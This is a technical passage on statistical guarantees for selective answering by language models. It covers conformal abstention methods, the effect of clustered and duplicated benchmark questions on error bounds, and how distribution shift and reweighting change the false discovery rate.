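*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* tests CIC on TriviaQA with seven models, splitting the data into equal halves 100 times. The confidence score is semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, and an answer counts as correct if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. The table gives the results for four of the models with the exact binomial bound. At the 5% target, the answer rates and error rates come only from the splits where CIC found a threshold.

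| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Target 5%: splits with a threshold | Answered | Error rate | Target 10%: answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 1 of 100 | 29.9% | 5.7% | 56.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 66 of 100 | 23.8% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 100 of 100 | 71.6% | 4.2% | 93.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 of 100 | 62.1% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 8.8% |

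The experiment's higher targets of 15%, 20% and 25% hardly test the method. No model has an error rate above 16.9% when it answers every question, so at 20% and 25% the system answers everything and meets the target without any selection. The same is true of five of the seven models at 15%. The 5% and 10% targets are more informative, and at 10% the average error rate stayed below the target for every model.

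A less accurate model can answer more questions. At a target of 5%, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 71.6% of questions and Qwen2.5-14B answered 62.1%, although LLaMA made more errors overall. LLaMA's semantic entropy probably separates right answers from wrong ones better than Qwen's does.

Hoeffding's bound was too loose for the 5% target. Six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold in any split, and LLaMA-3.1-8B had an acceptable threshold in 48 splits.

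An error rate can be misleading when it is computed only from the splits where a threshold was certified. Vicuna-7B's 5.7% comes from one split out of 100. The calibration half of that split had unusually few errors, which left unusually many in the test half. In the other 99 splits, the calibration half contained too many errors to certify any threshold. The high-probability guarantee counts those 99 abstentions as successes, so one failure in 100 would be well within δ = 5%.

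The CommonsenseQA result for CIC with Vicuna-13B is less clear. CIC found a threshold at the 5% target in 14 splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%. If most of those thresholds had a true FDR above 5%, the share of failures could exceed δ = 5%, but the average doesn't show how many did. The paper also does not give the value of δ used in its experiments.

The experiments also use CIC's published algorithm, which CIC's theorem does not cover. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-3B and a target of 10%, the percentage of wrong answers stayed between 7.1% and 8.1% as the share of the data used for calibration fell from half to a tenth.

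### ACS and batches of a thousand questions

Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025) extended conformal alignment in *ACS* (adaptive conformal selection). Conformal alignment fixes its ranking of answers before it uses the calibration labels, whereas ACS can improve the ranking during selection. ACS starts with all the answers and discards the least promising one at each step. When it discards a calibration answer, it reveals that answer's label, and every 20 steps it uses the revealed labels to retrain the ranking model. It stops when the estimated error rate among the remaining test answers meets the target, and the system gives those answers.

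The question-answering experiments used CoQA and TriviaQA with two older models, LLaMA-2-13B-chat and OPT-13B. Each run used 1,000 test questions and 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled questions, and an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3. On CoQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, Gui and colleagues report that both ACS and the fixed-ranking method kept the batch FDR at the 10% target, averaged over 200 runs. ACS selected more of the correct answers than the fixed-ranking method did. The gain was largest with 100 labelled questions and a ranking model that needs a lot of training data, which makes sense because each revealed label then adds the most.

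In a variant for systems with human reviewers, people label the test answers that ACS discards, and those labels also go into the retraining. The extra labels gave a further gain, again mainly when labels were scarce.

The guarantee concerns the batch FDR, so the average over runs is the right quantity to check. If the error rate of single runs has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of 200 independent runs has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so an excess of one point would be visible.

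### What a random split leaves untested

Randomly splitting any dataset into calibration and test questions makes the two parts exchangeable, as Gui and colleagues note in their paper on conformal alignment. The experiment therefore cannot show whether exchangeability will hold when the method is used. If the error rate is too high by more than chance allows, the proof or the code must be wrong.

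In the earlier example of film and medical questions, a hundred random splits would confirm the FDR of 9% but would not reveal the clinic's FDR of 21%.

Even as a check of the mathematics, a random split only tests the cases that the dataset contains. LEC's finite-sample theorem is false, but its average error rates in the table above are below the target. The counterexample requires a score that is unrelated to correctness, and the scores in these experiments are related to it. Researchers could create the difficult case by shuffling the scores among the answers and setting the target slightly below the model's overall error rate, which would test the theorem more severely than another hundred ordinary splits.

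Mistakes in the labels also go unnoticed, because the same criterion is used to label the calibration and evaluation parts. Suppose 9% of the answers given fail the similarity test, and another 4% are wrong but similar enough in wording to pass. Every split will show an error rate of about 9%, although 13% of the answers are wrong. The same can happen in the selective code generation of Jeong and colleagues if programs are checked with the same unit tests in both calibration and evaluation.

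A random split also doesn't capture change over time. Lin and Dong generated all answers and scores once and reused them for every split, which makes the comparison between methods fair but leaves out later changes to the model or the facts. In their CoQA experiment, many questions share a conversation with other questions, so a split that ignores this can put part of a conversation in the calibration set and the rest in the test set.

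## How real question sets depart from independent draws

Real question sets break both conditions of the binomial proof, independence and identical distribution. Dependence between the questions makes the bound's stated confidence too high, but the bound still describes the intended population. It no longer describes that population when the distribution differs.

Suppose a hospital calibrates a system on 1,000 questions. If all of them came from just twenty of its patients, the estimated FDR could be far too high or too low, depending on which patients they were. Questions from more patients would fix this. If the 1,000 questions instead came from 1,000 patients of a dental practice, the estimate might be precise, but it would be an estimate of the dental practice's FDR rather than the hospital's, no matter how many more questions came from that practice.

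### Questions that share a passage

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) contains 127,000 questions about 8,399 short passages, or about 15 per passage. Two crowd workers hold a conversation about each passage, one asking questions and the other answering. In a conversation about a woman's birthday, the questioner asks whether she expects visitors, then "How many?" and then "Who?" A model that misreads the sentence about the visitors will probably get both follow-ups wrong. In a sample of 150 questions, about 70% referred back to earlier turns.

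Survey statisticians measure the cost of such grouping with the design effect. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the correlation between the errors of two answers in the same group, where an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. If each answer has variance v, the number of errors in a group of g answers has variance gv from the individual answers, plus ρv for each of the g(g − 1) ordered pairs. The total is gv[1 + (g − 1)ρ], compared with gv for independent answers. The design effect is the ratio of the two:

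1 + (g − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. With five answers per group and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 1,500 answers provide as much information as 500 independent ones.

By a normal approximation, an upper bound that should fall below the true FDR 5% of the time then does so about 17% of the time. The failure rate grows by a larger factor for stricter bounds. If the allowed failure probability is set to 0.05/23 to correct for testing 23 rules, the bound fails about 5% of the time, which cancels the whole correction.

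The damage also depends on how researchers sample from the groups. A calibration set of 600 questions made up of 40 whole conversations, each with 15 questions, has a design effect of 3.8 at ρ = 0.2, so it carries about as much information as 160 independent questions. If the 600 questions are instead drawn at random from 500 such conversations, each shares its conversation with only about one other sampled question on average, and the design effect falls to about 1.2. Labelling a few questions from each of many conversations therefore yields far more information for the same work.

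### How the CoQA studies split their data

The published experiments with selective answering on CoQA appear to split the data by question. Gui and colleagues took 7,700 questions from the development file, which contains 500 conversations according to Hugging Face's *CoQA* dataset card. They sampled individual questions at random and describe no step to keep questions from the same conversation together. Gui and colleagues used the same set-up for ACS. Lin and Dong report calibration set sizes in examples and never say that they split by conversation.

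The largest experiment on conformal alignment used 600 questions for calibration. If all conversations are equally long, about 69% of the test questions share a passage with at least one calibration question. That figure rises to about 99% if we also count the labelled questions used to train the confidence score.

The experiments are still valid tests of the mathematics, but their error rates apply to further questions about the same 500 passages. A user who uploads a new document is asking about a different passage, which may be harder or easier. Splitting the data by question cannot show how much the error rate varies between passages. The original CoQA split avoids this problem because Reddy and colleagues assigned whole passages to the training, development or test set.

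The prompts may also make the turns of a conversation look less dependent than they would be in use. Gui and colleagues' prompts contain the passage and additional question–answer pairs, presumably the earlier turns with their reference answers. A deployed system's prompts would instead contain its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones, so one mistake could cause several more.

### PriceCheck: five models and 500 problems

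PriceCheck, which Lee, Lee and colleagues published in September 2026, measures grouping in unusual detail. Five models, all fine-tuned from one 8-billion-parameter model, each attempted the same 500 competition mathematics problems. Software could extract an answer from 2,331 of the 2,500 attempts, and 99 of those answers were wrong. The 2,331 answers cover 492 problems, an average of 4.74 answers per problem.

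PriceCheck can check an answer by having a model solve the problem again or by using a backward probe, in which one model writes out reasoning that leads to the proposed answer and another tries to recover the answer from that reasoning. PriceCheck describes each check by how much compute it uses and how often it agrees with right and with wrong answers. Having the 8-billion-parameter model solve the problem again once agreed with 80.2% of right answers and 9.0% of wrong ones. A check based on the model's stated confidence agreed with 72.5% of right answers and 54.5% of wrong ones, so it barely separates the two.

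The 23 candidate rules combine these checks. One accepts an answer if three re-solves all agree with it. Another, the adaptive vote, keeps re-solving until two results agree with the answer or three disagree. The system gives the answer in the first case and abstains in the second. Values fitted on 100 labelled answers predicted which combinations would accept more answers, with a rank correlation of 0.97 over 118 combinations.

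At the 1.5% target, PriceCheck accepted 76.1% of the answers on average, and its highest test error rate on any split was 1.06%. When every method accepted the same number of answers, PriceCheck accepted 44 wrong ones over the 15 splits, compared with 60 for a language model prompted to judge the answers and 97 for a reward model trained to score each step of a solution.

These results don't account for the search that produced the 23 rules, so Lee, Lee and colleagues also repeated the search on one third of the problems, calibrated on another third and tested on the rest. This procedure certified a rule at 1.5% in just 10 of 20 repeats, probably in part because the calibration third holds only about 690 answers.

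### What the repeated problems do to the bound

The intraclass correlation of the errors is 0.45. If one model gets a problem wrong, another model gets it wrong about 47% of the time, compared with 4% overall. The design effect is 1 + 3.74 × 0.45 = 2.7, so the 2,331 answers are equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

Acceptance decisions are also linked. PriceCheck generates one set of re-solves per problem and compares every model's answer with it, so models that make the same mistake pass or fail together. The 1,857 answers accepted by the adaptive vote come from only 390 problems.

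Lee, Lee and colleagues therefore computed the 95% upper bound on the error rate in three ways. The first treats all accepted answers as independent. The second counts each problem once, by dividing both the accepted answers and the errors by the average number of accepted answers per problem. The third uses one random answer per problem, averaged over 5,000 draws. The table gives the results for three of PriceCheck's rules and the step-scoring reward model.

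| Rule | Answers accepted | Wrong | Problems | All answers | Each problem once | One random answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agreeing re-solves | 1,665 | 3 | 341 | 0.47% | 1.20% | 1.27% |
| Small model first, large model if undecided | 1,798 | 7 | 375 | 0.73% | 1.45% | 1.44% |
| Adaptive vote | 1,857 | 10 | 390 | 0.91% | 1.64% | 1.92% |
| Reward model | 1,724 | 16 | 418 | 1.41% | 2.14% | 2.46% |

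The adaptive vote, which PriceCheck selected on 7 of the 15 splits, no longer meets the 1.5% target when each problem is counted only once. That calculation is pessimistic because it treats all answers to a problem as right or wrong together. With the measured correlation of 0.45, dividing both counts by the design effect gives a bound of about 1.3%, which is within the target. Whether the rule meets the target depends on how cautiously one treats the dependence. None of these bounds includes the correction for choosing among 23 rules.

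In simulations, the cautious method, which counts each problem once, wrongly certified a rule at most 3.6% of the time, within the 5% allowance. As the correlation between answers rose, the bound that treats all answers as independent failed more often than its guarantee allows. The simulations support the cautious method for data like these, but they do not prove that it works for every kind of grouping.

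When the researchers kept only one answer per problem for calibration, no rule could pass at 1.5% in any of 300 trials after the correction for testing 23 rules. With that correction, certifying a rule takes 406 accepted answers without an error, but a rule that accepts 80% of answers yields only about 390 from 492 problems. Testing the rules in a fixed order, without dividing δ by 23, certified a rule in 22 or 23 of the 300 trials, depending on the order.

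One can also keep all the answers and still have a proof by adding up LEC's loss over the answers to each problem and treating each total as a single observation. If the problems are i.i.d., so are the totals, however strongly the answers within a problem depend on each other. As with single answers, a fixed rule meets the target if and only if the expected total is zero or less, and one can test that with Hoeffding's inequality. However, the bound is loose, because a total over five answers can have five times the range of a single loss.

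### Holding out models or holding out problems

In PriceCheck's five splits by model, nearly every test problem also appears in the calibration set with other models' answers, which isn't the case in its ten splits by problem. Because models tend to get the same problems wrong, the test error rate in the splits by model tends to resemble the calibration error rate, and a low test error rate is weaker evidence about new problems.

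The prompted judge's answer rate fell from 76.2% on the splits by model to 66.2% on the splits by problem, and PriceCheck's fell from 79.8% to 74.2%. Most of the fall probably comes from the smaller calibration sets in the splits by problem, rather than from the problems being new. Smaller calibration sets require stricter rules even when every answer is independent, whereas shared problems should mainly affect the measured error rate and not the answer rate. Repeating the splits by model with equally small calibration sets would show whether this explanation is right.

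### Near-duplicates and memorised answers

Conversations and repeated problems carry labels that identify the group, but datasets also contain unlabeled repetition. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) looked for such repetition between the training and test sets of three popular datasets. A test question counted as overlapping if a training question paraphrased it and had the same answer. Software misses some paraphrases and reports false ones, so three expert annotators compared similar questions by hand. A separate count covered test questions that merely share a reference answer with a training question. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the results.

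| Dataset | Test questions with a duplicate in training | Test questions with a shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA lists about 14 acceptable answers per question and Natural Questions lists 1.2, which helps explain why TriviaQA has a higher share of repeated answers. In Natural Questions, overlapping test questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates each.

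A calibration set is usually much smaller than these training sets, so it contains fewer duplicates. In a random twentieth of the Natural Questions training set, a test question with duplicates in the full set would have 0.14 on average, and fewer than 5% of all test questions would have any. Such duplicates probably reduce the effective sample size only slightly.

A language model may have memorised the answers to benchmark questions that it saw during training. If it has, the benchmark is a different population from users' questions. Suppose a model has memorised a third of a benchmark. The system answers 90% of those questions with an error rate of 3%, and 40% of the others with an error rate of 15%. Its FDR is 8.6% on the benchmark, within a target of 10%, but 15% on questions the model has not seen. Selecting answers by confidence score makes the problem harder to see, because it raises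 the memorised share from a third of the questions to more than half of the answers.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* interprets the overlap study as evidence that question-answering models of the time relied on memorising. For a current model, overlap with web-scale training text matters more than overlap with one dataset's training set. The 2020 percentages do not measure this web-scale overlap, which could be lower or much higher.

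### Answers that expire

Whether an answer can change over time depends on whether the dataset supplies a passage to answer from. One CoQA passage describes the 2013 election for governor of Virginia, and it comes with a question about which candidate is winning. The answer depends only on the passage, so it stays the same. In a dataset without passages, the answer to "Who is the governor of Virginia?" can change at the next election.

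The reference answers in a dataset also go out of date. If the labels date from 2020, a model with outdated knowledge can score well, while a model that correctly names the current governor is marked wrong. The measured FDR can therefore be too low for an old model and too high for a new one, and a random split of the dataset won't reveal either error.

Even slow changes in facts can push a system over its FDR limit if it operates close to that limit. If a tenth of the answers given concern facts that each have a one-in-five chance of changing within a year, the FDR rises by almost 2 percentage points per year. A system calibrated to 9% would then exceed a 10% limit in about six months. Datasets such as SituatedQA and StreamingQA account for such changes by attaching dates to questions.

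The questions people ask also change with the news, which creates dependence as well as drift. Suppose a week's log contains 2,000 questions about 50 news stories, 40 on each, and errors about the same story have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 8.8, so the log carries about as much information as 230 independent questions. Most of the stories will be new the following week, but splitting the log at random puts every story in both halves, just as splitting CoQA by question puts its passages in both halves. Calibrating on earlier weeks and testing on later ones is a more realistic test, though a single such test covers only the changes that happened in those weeks.

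### Benchmark questions and users' questions

The people who build a benchmark decide what a typical question looks like. In CoQA, questioners read the passage before asking about it, whereas users of a document assistant mostly ask because they have not read the document. The CoQA software also prompts questioners to rephrase if they use a word from the passage, and Reddy and colleagues preferred passages with several people or events because these lead to more interesting conversations.

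CoQA and the second version of SQuAD show how much such decisions matter. Questions average 5.5 words in CoQA and 10.1 in SQuAD. About 20% of CoQA's answers are "yes" or "no", compared with 0.1% of SQuAD's. Only 1.3% of CoQA's questions have no answer in the passage, compared with a third of SQuAD's, because its creators added such questions on purpose.

The share of unanswerable questions can affect the FDR considerably. Suppose a system answers half of the answerable questions and gets 8% of those answers wrong. It also answers a fifth of the unanswerable questions, and all of those answers are wrong. If 1.3% of questions are unanswerable, as in CoQA, the FDR is 8.5%. If 20% of users' questions have no answer in the document, the FDR is 16%.

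Cleaning the data also changes the population. PriceCheck's pool excludes 169 attempts without an extractable answer, 149 of which hit the output length limit. Wrong answers make up 4.25% of the pool, but the failure rate is 10.7% if the excluded attempts count as failures. Including these attempts lowers the answer rate from 76.1% to about 71% but leaves the FDR unchanged, because the system has no answer to give on them.

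A check that works well on one benchmark may work badly on another in the same subject. On Minerva, a harder set of mathematics questions, Lee, Lee and colleagues found that a re-solve agreed with 43.5% of wrong answers, compared with 9.0% in the main experiment. The models were also wrong much more often, on 37.5% of the questions. These figures give an FDR of about 0.5% on the main set and about 24% on Minerva for a rule that accepts an answer after one agreeing re-solve. Both sets contain mathematics questions with definite answers, and they probably resemble each other more than either resembles what people type into a chatbot.

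## How far a change in the questions can raise the error rate

How far the FDR can rise on a new set of questions, such as Minerva, depends on how the questions change and how often the system answers. Here, the model, score and threshold stay fixed, and only the distribution of questions and correct answers varies.

### A different mix of the same questions

Suppose a system answers 80% of easy questions and gets 5% of those answers wrong. It answers 50% of hard questions and gets 30% of those answers wrong. The table shows its results on 1,000 questions before and after swapping the shares of easy and hard questions.

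| Mix | Easy: answered | Easy: wrong | Hard: answered | Hard: wrong | Answer rate | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy, 200 hard | 640 | 32 | 100 | 30 | 74% | 62/740 = 8.4% |
| 200 easy, 800 hard | 160 | 8 | 400 | 120 | 56% | 128/560 = 22.9% |

The FDR nearly triples even though the system handles each kind of question as before. The FDR is the average of the error rates on easy questions (5%) and hard questions (30%), weighted by each group's share of the answers given. Hard questions supply 14% of the answers in the first mix and 71% in the second. The system abstains more often on hard questions than on easy ones, but this barely lowers the FDR. If it answered 80% of the hard questions too, the FDR in the second mix would be 25%.

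Because the FDR is an average, no mix of these two groups can push it above 30%. The system meets a 10% target as long as hard questions make up no more than about 29% of the total. An operator who can recognise the groups could certify a separate threshold for each, and then wouldn't need to know the mix. Separate thresholds don't protect against changes within a group, such as hard questions becoming harder.

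### The worst case for a given amount of shift

Often nobody can list the groups, but shift can be measured more generally by the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If d is 0.05, no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points. An event can involve the question, the model's answer and whether that answer is right, so d covers both covariate shift and concept shift.

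Let r be the FDR and c the answer rate under the calibration distribution. The system then gives a wrong answer with probability rc and a right one with probability (1 − r)c. After the shift, the first probability is at most rc + d and the second is at least (1 − r)c − d. The FDR is highest when both reach these limits, which gives

(rc + d) / (rc + d + (1 − r)c − d) = r + d/c.

If d is larger than (1 − r)c, the shift can remove every right answer, so the FDR can reach 1.

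For r = 0.05, c = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the worst-case error rate is 0.15. Before the shift, the system answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 25 wrong. The shift can affect 50 questions. If it replaces 50 that the system answered correctly with 50 that it answers wrongly, 75 of the 500 answers are wrong. The new questions may be ones the model would always have got wrong, or the old questions with new correct answers.

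A shift can raise the error rate more when the system answers fewer questions, because there are fewer right answers to dilute the extra errors. With the same r and d, the worst case is 30% for a system that answers a fifth of all questions and 55% for one that answers a tenth. Raising the threshold can therefore make the worst case worse. If a higher threshold lowers r from 5% to 2% but also lowers c from 50% to 20%, the worst case for d = 0.05 rises from 15% to 27%. A higher threshold may still be better in practice, since most shifts do not concentrate on the questions where the model is most confident, but the bound also covers shifts that do.

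The binomial upper bound U can replace r. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the FDR after the shift is then at most U + d/c. Lee and colleagues used a default target of 25% and reported answer rates of 73% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 32% for Alpaca-7B. At those answer rates, if the rules only just meet the target, a shift of d = 0.05 could raise the FDR to about 32% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 41% for Alpaca-7B.

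To meet a target error rate of ε after the shift, calibration has to certify an error rate of at most ε − d/c before it. With ε = 10% and d = 0.02, that limit is 6% if the system answers half of all questions. If it answers a fifth, the limit is 0%, which no finite calibration set can certify.

This bound can be very loose. The two mixes in the table are 0.6 apart in total variation, which gives a bound of about 89%, but the FDR rose only to 22.9%. The derivation needs only the probabilities of a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Those changed from 67.8%, 6.2% and 26.0% to 43.2%, 12.8% and 44.0%, a distance of about 0.25, which gives a bound of 42%. But computing this smaller distance requires labels for the new questions, and anyone who has those can estimate the FDR directly.

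### When no question becomes much more common

A different way to limit the shift is to assume that no kind of question becomes much more or less common. The density ratio w is the probability of a question under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Under covariate shift, suppose w lies between a and b for every question that the system answers. The probability of a wrong answer then grows at most by the factor b, and the probability of a right answer shrinks at most to a times its old value. Dividing one by the other gives a bound on the odds of error:

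r′/(1 − r′) ≤ (b/a) · r/(1 − r),

where r′ is the new FDR. If every kind of question becomes at most twice as common and at least half as common, b/a is 4. An FDR of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which can rise to 4 to 19, an FDR of 17.4%.

The answer rate does not appear in this bound. A limit on the density ratio only allows existing errors to become more common, so an FDR of zero stays at zero. A limit on total variation also allows a shift to introduce errors of a kind that never occurred before.

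In the table, easy questions have a ratio of 0.25 and hard ones a ratio of 4, so b/a is 16 and the bound is 59%. Measuring how often the system answers the new questions gives a tighter bound and requires no labels. If it answers a fraction c′ of them, the FDR is at most b · rc/c′, which here is 4 × 6.2% / 56%, or 44%.

The bound also extends to concept shift if the ratio compares pairs of a question and its correctness label. A limit b on this ratio is much harder to justify. If an election makes a previously certain-to-be-correct answer wrong, the pair of that question and the label "wrong" had probability zero before the election, so no finite b covers the change.

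### Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability

Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate answers, and a shift in the questions can reduce its coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds this loss without assuming anything about the joint distribution of the data. The proof swaps the test example with one calibration example at a time. The loss in coverage is at most a weighted average, over the calibration examples, of the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and swapped sequences.

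If the examples are independent and each calibration example is at distance d from the test example, the swap changes the distribution at two positions, and the distance between the sequences is at most 2d − d². This bound allows a shift of 0.05 to lower coverage from 90% to about 80%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that when all the calibration examples come from one distribution, a simpler argument limits the loss to at most d. This matches r + d/c with c = 1, because coverage counts every question, not only those a system chooses to answer.

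Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version that compares only the prediction errors, not the full data. This can make the distance smaller, as comparing the three outcomes instead of the full questions did. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares two distributions only by how often a number falls below each possible cutoff. In one of its examples, the total variation bound gives no useful guarantee, while the new bound still allows 90% coverage.

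The weights in the average let a user count recent questions more heavily. Suppose the distribution drifts by 0.0001 in total variation with each question, and the calibration set contains the last 1,000 questions. With equal weights, the bound on the lost coverage is 10 percentage points. If a question asked k questions ago has weight 0.99ᵏ, the bound is about 2 points, but the weighted set carries only as much information as about 200 equally weighted questions.

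The user must fix these weights in advance. If the data are exchangeable, the original guarantee still holds. Otherwise, the theorem is useful only if the user has reason to believe that the heavily weighted examples resemble the test example.

### Reweighting the calibration questions

Under covariate shift with a known density ratio w, we can compute the new FDR without assuming the worst case or collecting new labels. We weight each calibration question by w, then divide the weighted number of errors by the weighted number of answers. In the first row of the table, the weighted errors are 32 × 0.25 + 30 × 4 = 128 and the weighted answers are 640 × 0.25 + 100 × 4 = 560, so the FDR of the second mix is 22.9%.

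*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives conformal prediction a finite-sample guarantee when the distribution of inputs changes. The method weights each calibration score by the ratio of its example's density under the new distribution to its density under the old one. It also includes the test example, with its own weight and the worst possible score, so a test example much more typical of the new distribution than of the old one gets a wide prediction set.

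"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested a weighted form of conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to create a known shift. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average. The weighted method covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This was a favourable case, because the data had just five input variables and the shift followed a simple formula.

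*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) obtains a high-probability guarantee by a different method. It keeps each calibration example with probability w/b, where w is the example's density ratio and b is again an upper limit on that ratio, and discards the rest. The remaining examples are i.i.d. draws from the new distribution, so the binomial bound applies to them. The proof is for prediction sets, but the same argument works for a single confidence threshold.

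With 800 easy and 200 hard calibration questions and b = 4, the method keeps every hard question and one in 16 easy questions. This gives about 250 questions in the new 20:80 mix, of which the system answers about 140. In general, the method keeps about n/b of n labelled questions. At the answer rates in the table, collecting the 59 error-free answers needed to certify a 5% target at δ = 0.05 takes about 80 labelled questions without a shift and about 420 with this shift. The guarantee applies only if the questions to keep are drawn at random once, not if the best of several draws is used.

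When the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues use an interval for each one and assume the least favourable values, which are the top of the interval for examples with errors and the bottom for those without. They tested this on images from six styles, with 345 possible labels, a target error rate of 10% and 50,000 calibration images. When the images shifted towards infographics, a method that assumed i.i.d. data had an error rate of 36.3%, and theirs had 7.8%. Their method achieved this by listing an average of 216 of the 345 labels per image. Under a similar shift, a selective system would probably have to abstain on most questions.

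Weights can also be used with methods like LEC. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a finite-sample result for weighted losses that, like LEC's, are not monotone. Its error term grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Cutting off large weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it. The result assumes the density ratio is known and leaves open what guarantee holds when it is estimated.

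### How much information the weights leave

Weighting makes the estimate depend on fewer questions. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

If 800 questions have weight 0.25 and 200 have weight 4, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the smaller effective sample size explained the extra spread in their results. Coverage varied about as much with the weighted method as with ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, when the number of unshifted examples matched the effective sample size in their experiments.

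For an FDR, the weights of the questions that the system answers matter most. In the example, it answers 640 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the effective size of those 740 is about 191. Suppose instead that 100 questions, all of which the system declines, have weight 5.5 and the other 900 have weight 0.5. The effective size of the whole set is again 308, but the 740 accepted answers now have equal weights, so their effective size is 740.

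*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a system that must keep its FDR below a target while answering at least a fixed share of the new questions. In one family of simulations, the number of labels the method required had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the accepted answers, but only 0.03 with the effective size of the whole set.

In their analysis, such a guarantee also needs labelled calibration questions to establish the error rate and unlabelled new questions to establish the answer rate. In both cases, halving the margin between what the system can achieve and what the operator demands requires about four times as much data.

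### Weighted p-values for a batch

The p-values behind conformal alignment can also be weighted. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, replace the counts in them with sums of weights. For test answer j, the p-value becomes

pⱼ = (wⱼ + total weight of wrong calibration answers scoring at least sⱼ) / (wⱼ + total weight of all calibration answers).

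Weighting the p-values raises the evidence required for questions that are rare in the calibration set. With 80 easy and 20 hard calibration questions, the smallest possible p-value without weights is 1/101, or about 1%. With weights, it is 4/104, or 3.8%, for a hard question and about 0.25% for an easy one.

The standard proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the batch FDR does not apply to weighted p-values. It requires the p-values to tend to rise and fall together, as they do without weights. Jin and Candès construct a weighted case where a small p-value for one answer makes a larger one for another more likely. In their experiments, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still kept the batch FDR below its target, and they prove that it does so in the limit of a large calibration set if the weights are bounded.

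For a finite-sample guarantee, they developed weighted conformalized selection:

1. For each test answer j, recompute all the other p-values as if j were part of the calibration set.
2. Set j's own p-value to zero, run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and count the answers it selects. Call this number Rⱼ.
3. Keep answer j as a candidate if its original p-value is at most εRⱼ/m, where m is the batch size.
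4. Remove some candidates if necessary, because the numbers Rⱼ can differ from one answer to the next and may exceed the number of candidates.

With the correct weights, the batch FDR is at most ε. Jin and Candès tested the procedure on a screening dataset of 41,127 molecules, deliberately choosing the calibration molecules from it with a known bias. The error rate, averaged over 200 runs, stayed at or below each target (10%, 20% and 50%), apart from random fluctuation.

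They also show what wrong weights can cost. If every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the batch FDR is at most

εγ² / (1 + ε(γ² − 1)/m).

For a large batch, this is close to εγ². If the weights may be off by a factor of 1.2, a target of 10% becomes 14.4%, and with a factor of 1.5 it becomes 22.5%. For a batch of one question, the odds of error grow by at most a factor of γ². This matches the earlier density-ratio bound, because when the estimated weights range from 1/γ to γ times the true ones, the uncorrected shift has b/a = γ².

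### Estimating the ratio for text

In practice, one has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish calibration questions from new ones. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a question an 80% chance of being new, its density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Small errors in this probability matter most when the classifier is nearly certain that a question is new, since a probability of 98% gives a ratio of 49 and 99% gives a ratio of 99.

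Reweighting is hard for text because two sets of questions can differ in so many features. A classifier may separate benchmark questions from users' questions by greetings, typing errors or length, even if none of these affects whether the model answers correctly. The weights then become extreme and the effective sample size falls sharply. If the classifier separates the sets perfectly, every calibration question gets a weight near zero, and the labels can't be used to estimate anything.

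Much of the theory doesn't cover these cases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that many existing results assume a ratio that is bounded or known exactly. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions telescoping estimation for distributions too far apart to compare in one step. This method places intermediate distributions between them and multiplies the ratios of neighbouring ones. It helps estimate the ratio, but it can't supply labelled questions of kinds missing from the calibration set.

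Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to language models in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They argue that estimating the ratio from raw text is infeasible, so they convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of a few hundred to about a thousand numbers that represents its meaning, and train the classifier on those. A new prompt's own weight can still be so large that the prediction set contains every possible answer, so they replace that weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, they report more reliable coverage than with standard conformal prediction, especially under large shifts.

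That replacement suits a method that must always return a set of answers. A system that can abstain could instead treat a very large original weight as a warning, because it means the calibration set contains almost nothing like the new question.

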